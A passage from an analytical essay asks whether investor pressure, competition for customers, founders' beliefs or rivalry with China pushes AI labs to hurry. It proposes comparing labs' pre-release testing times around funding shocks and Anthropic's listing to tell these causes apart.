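Some investors might welcome a slowdown that applied to all labs. If every lab halved its spending on training and kept its customers, the lab in Amodei's example would make a profit of $75 billion instead of $50 billion. For an investor waiting for AGI, a two-year delay would reduce the present value of the payoff by about 17%, at a 10% discount rate. But even this investor should accept the delay if it raised the lab's chance of a payoff by more than about a fifth, say from 10% to 12.5%.

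Commentators mostly gave financial reasons for the fall in Anthropic's shares after the listing. *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) attributed the drop to growing doubts about the economics of AI. Three brokers stayed positive when the price first fell below $83, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026).

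The day after it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. The November round raised less money at a lower valuation. But by then investors had learned that OpenAI's revenue was smaller than reported, and AI shares had fallen sharply. Nobody can say how much of the shortfall was due to the shelved model. The November valuation was still 47% higher than the one in March, so investors evidently didn't treat the decision as a disaster.

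### Customers, founders and China

Labs have reasons to hurry that don't depend on investors' views of AGI, and the most immediate is competition for customers. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users who disliked several of its recent models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If falling behind for a few months reduces a lab's revenue in the same quarter, even an owner with no interest in AGI will want it to keep up. Competition for customers explains frequent releases well, but it explains less well why investors backed Safe Superintelligence, which had no customers.

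Founders held their own beliefs about AI before most of the money arrived. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's founders were already thinking in terms of a race when they started it later that year as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Founders also keep a great deal of power, for example through the voting rules at Anthropic and Meta.

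Investors still matter, because labs need money for computing power whatever they believe about a race. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019 after deciding that donations would never pay for what it wanted to build. But a founder who believes in a huge prize will look for investors who agree, so an outsider can't tell whether those investors influenced the founder or were chosen because they already agreed.

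Rivalry with China gives the labs and the government another reason not to slow down. Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, in Basu's words, so the government is reluctant to limit how fast the labs move. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that a Chinese lab could come close to the leaders with far less outside funding. This rivalry helps explain why American labs oppose slowing down unless foreign competitors do too, but not why they poach each other's researchers and undercut each other's prices, since companies worried only about China would have more reason to cooperate.

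### How to tell the causes apart

One way to test whether pressure from investors makes labs hurry is to compare labs with different owners, such as Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, and OpenAI, which depends on outside investors. If it does, OpenAI should spend less time than DeepMind testing a finished model, especially shortly before a funding round. If both spend about the same time, competition for customers looks like the better explanation for any hurry. The comparison is imperfect because Google also has a search business to protect and its own shareholders to please.

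A better comparison would follow the same lab before and after a sudden change in its funding, alongside a lab whose funding didn't change. Suppose OpenAI tested its models for 60 days before a funding shortfall and 40 days afterward, while Google went from 60 days to 50 over the same period. Ten days of OpenAI's cut would probably have a cause that affected both labs, such as tougher competition, and the shortfall might explain the other ten.

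Funding shocks rarely happen in isolation, so their effect on labs is hard to identify. OpenAI had trouble raising money in the autumn of 2026 while its sales were weak, and either could explain a change in its behaviour. FTX's collapse in November 2022 is also hard to interpret. It hit Anthropic's biggest backer for reasons unrelated to AI, but Anthropic already had the money, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, which could also explain a change in Anthropic's behaviour.

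Anthropic's listing helps separate the effect of public shareholders from the effect of more money, because the company was already rich. The extra $79 billion hardly changed what it could afford, but the listing gave it public shareholders and quarterly results to report. If it starts releasing models just before it reports results, or cuts testing after a bad quarter, pressure from shareholders will be a more likely cause than the extra money.

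Outsiders can't run most of these tests yet, because labs don't consistently publish when they finish training a model, how long they test it or how much computing power they use for safety work. The auditors that the labs have promised to hire could record all three, along with each time an executive overruled the safety team and whether a funding round was under way at the time.
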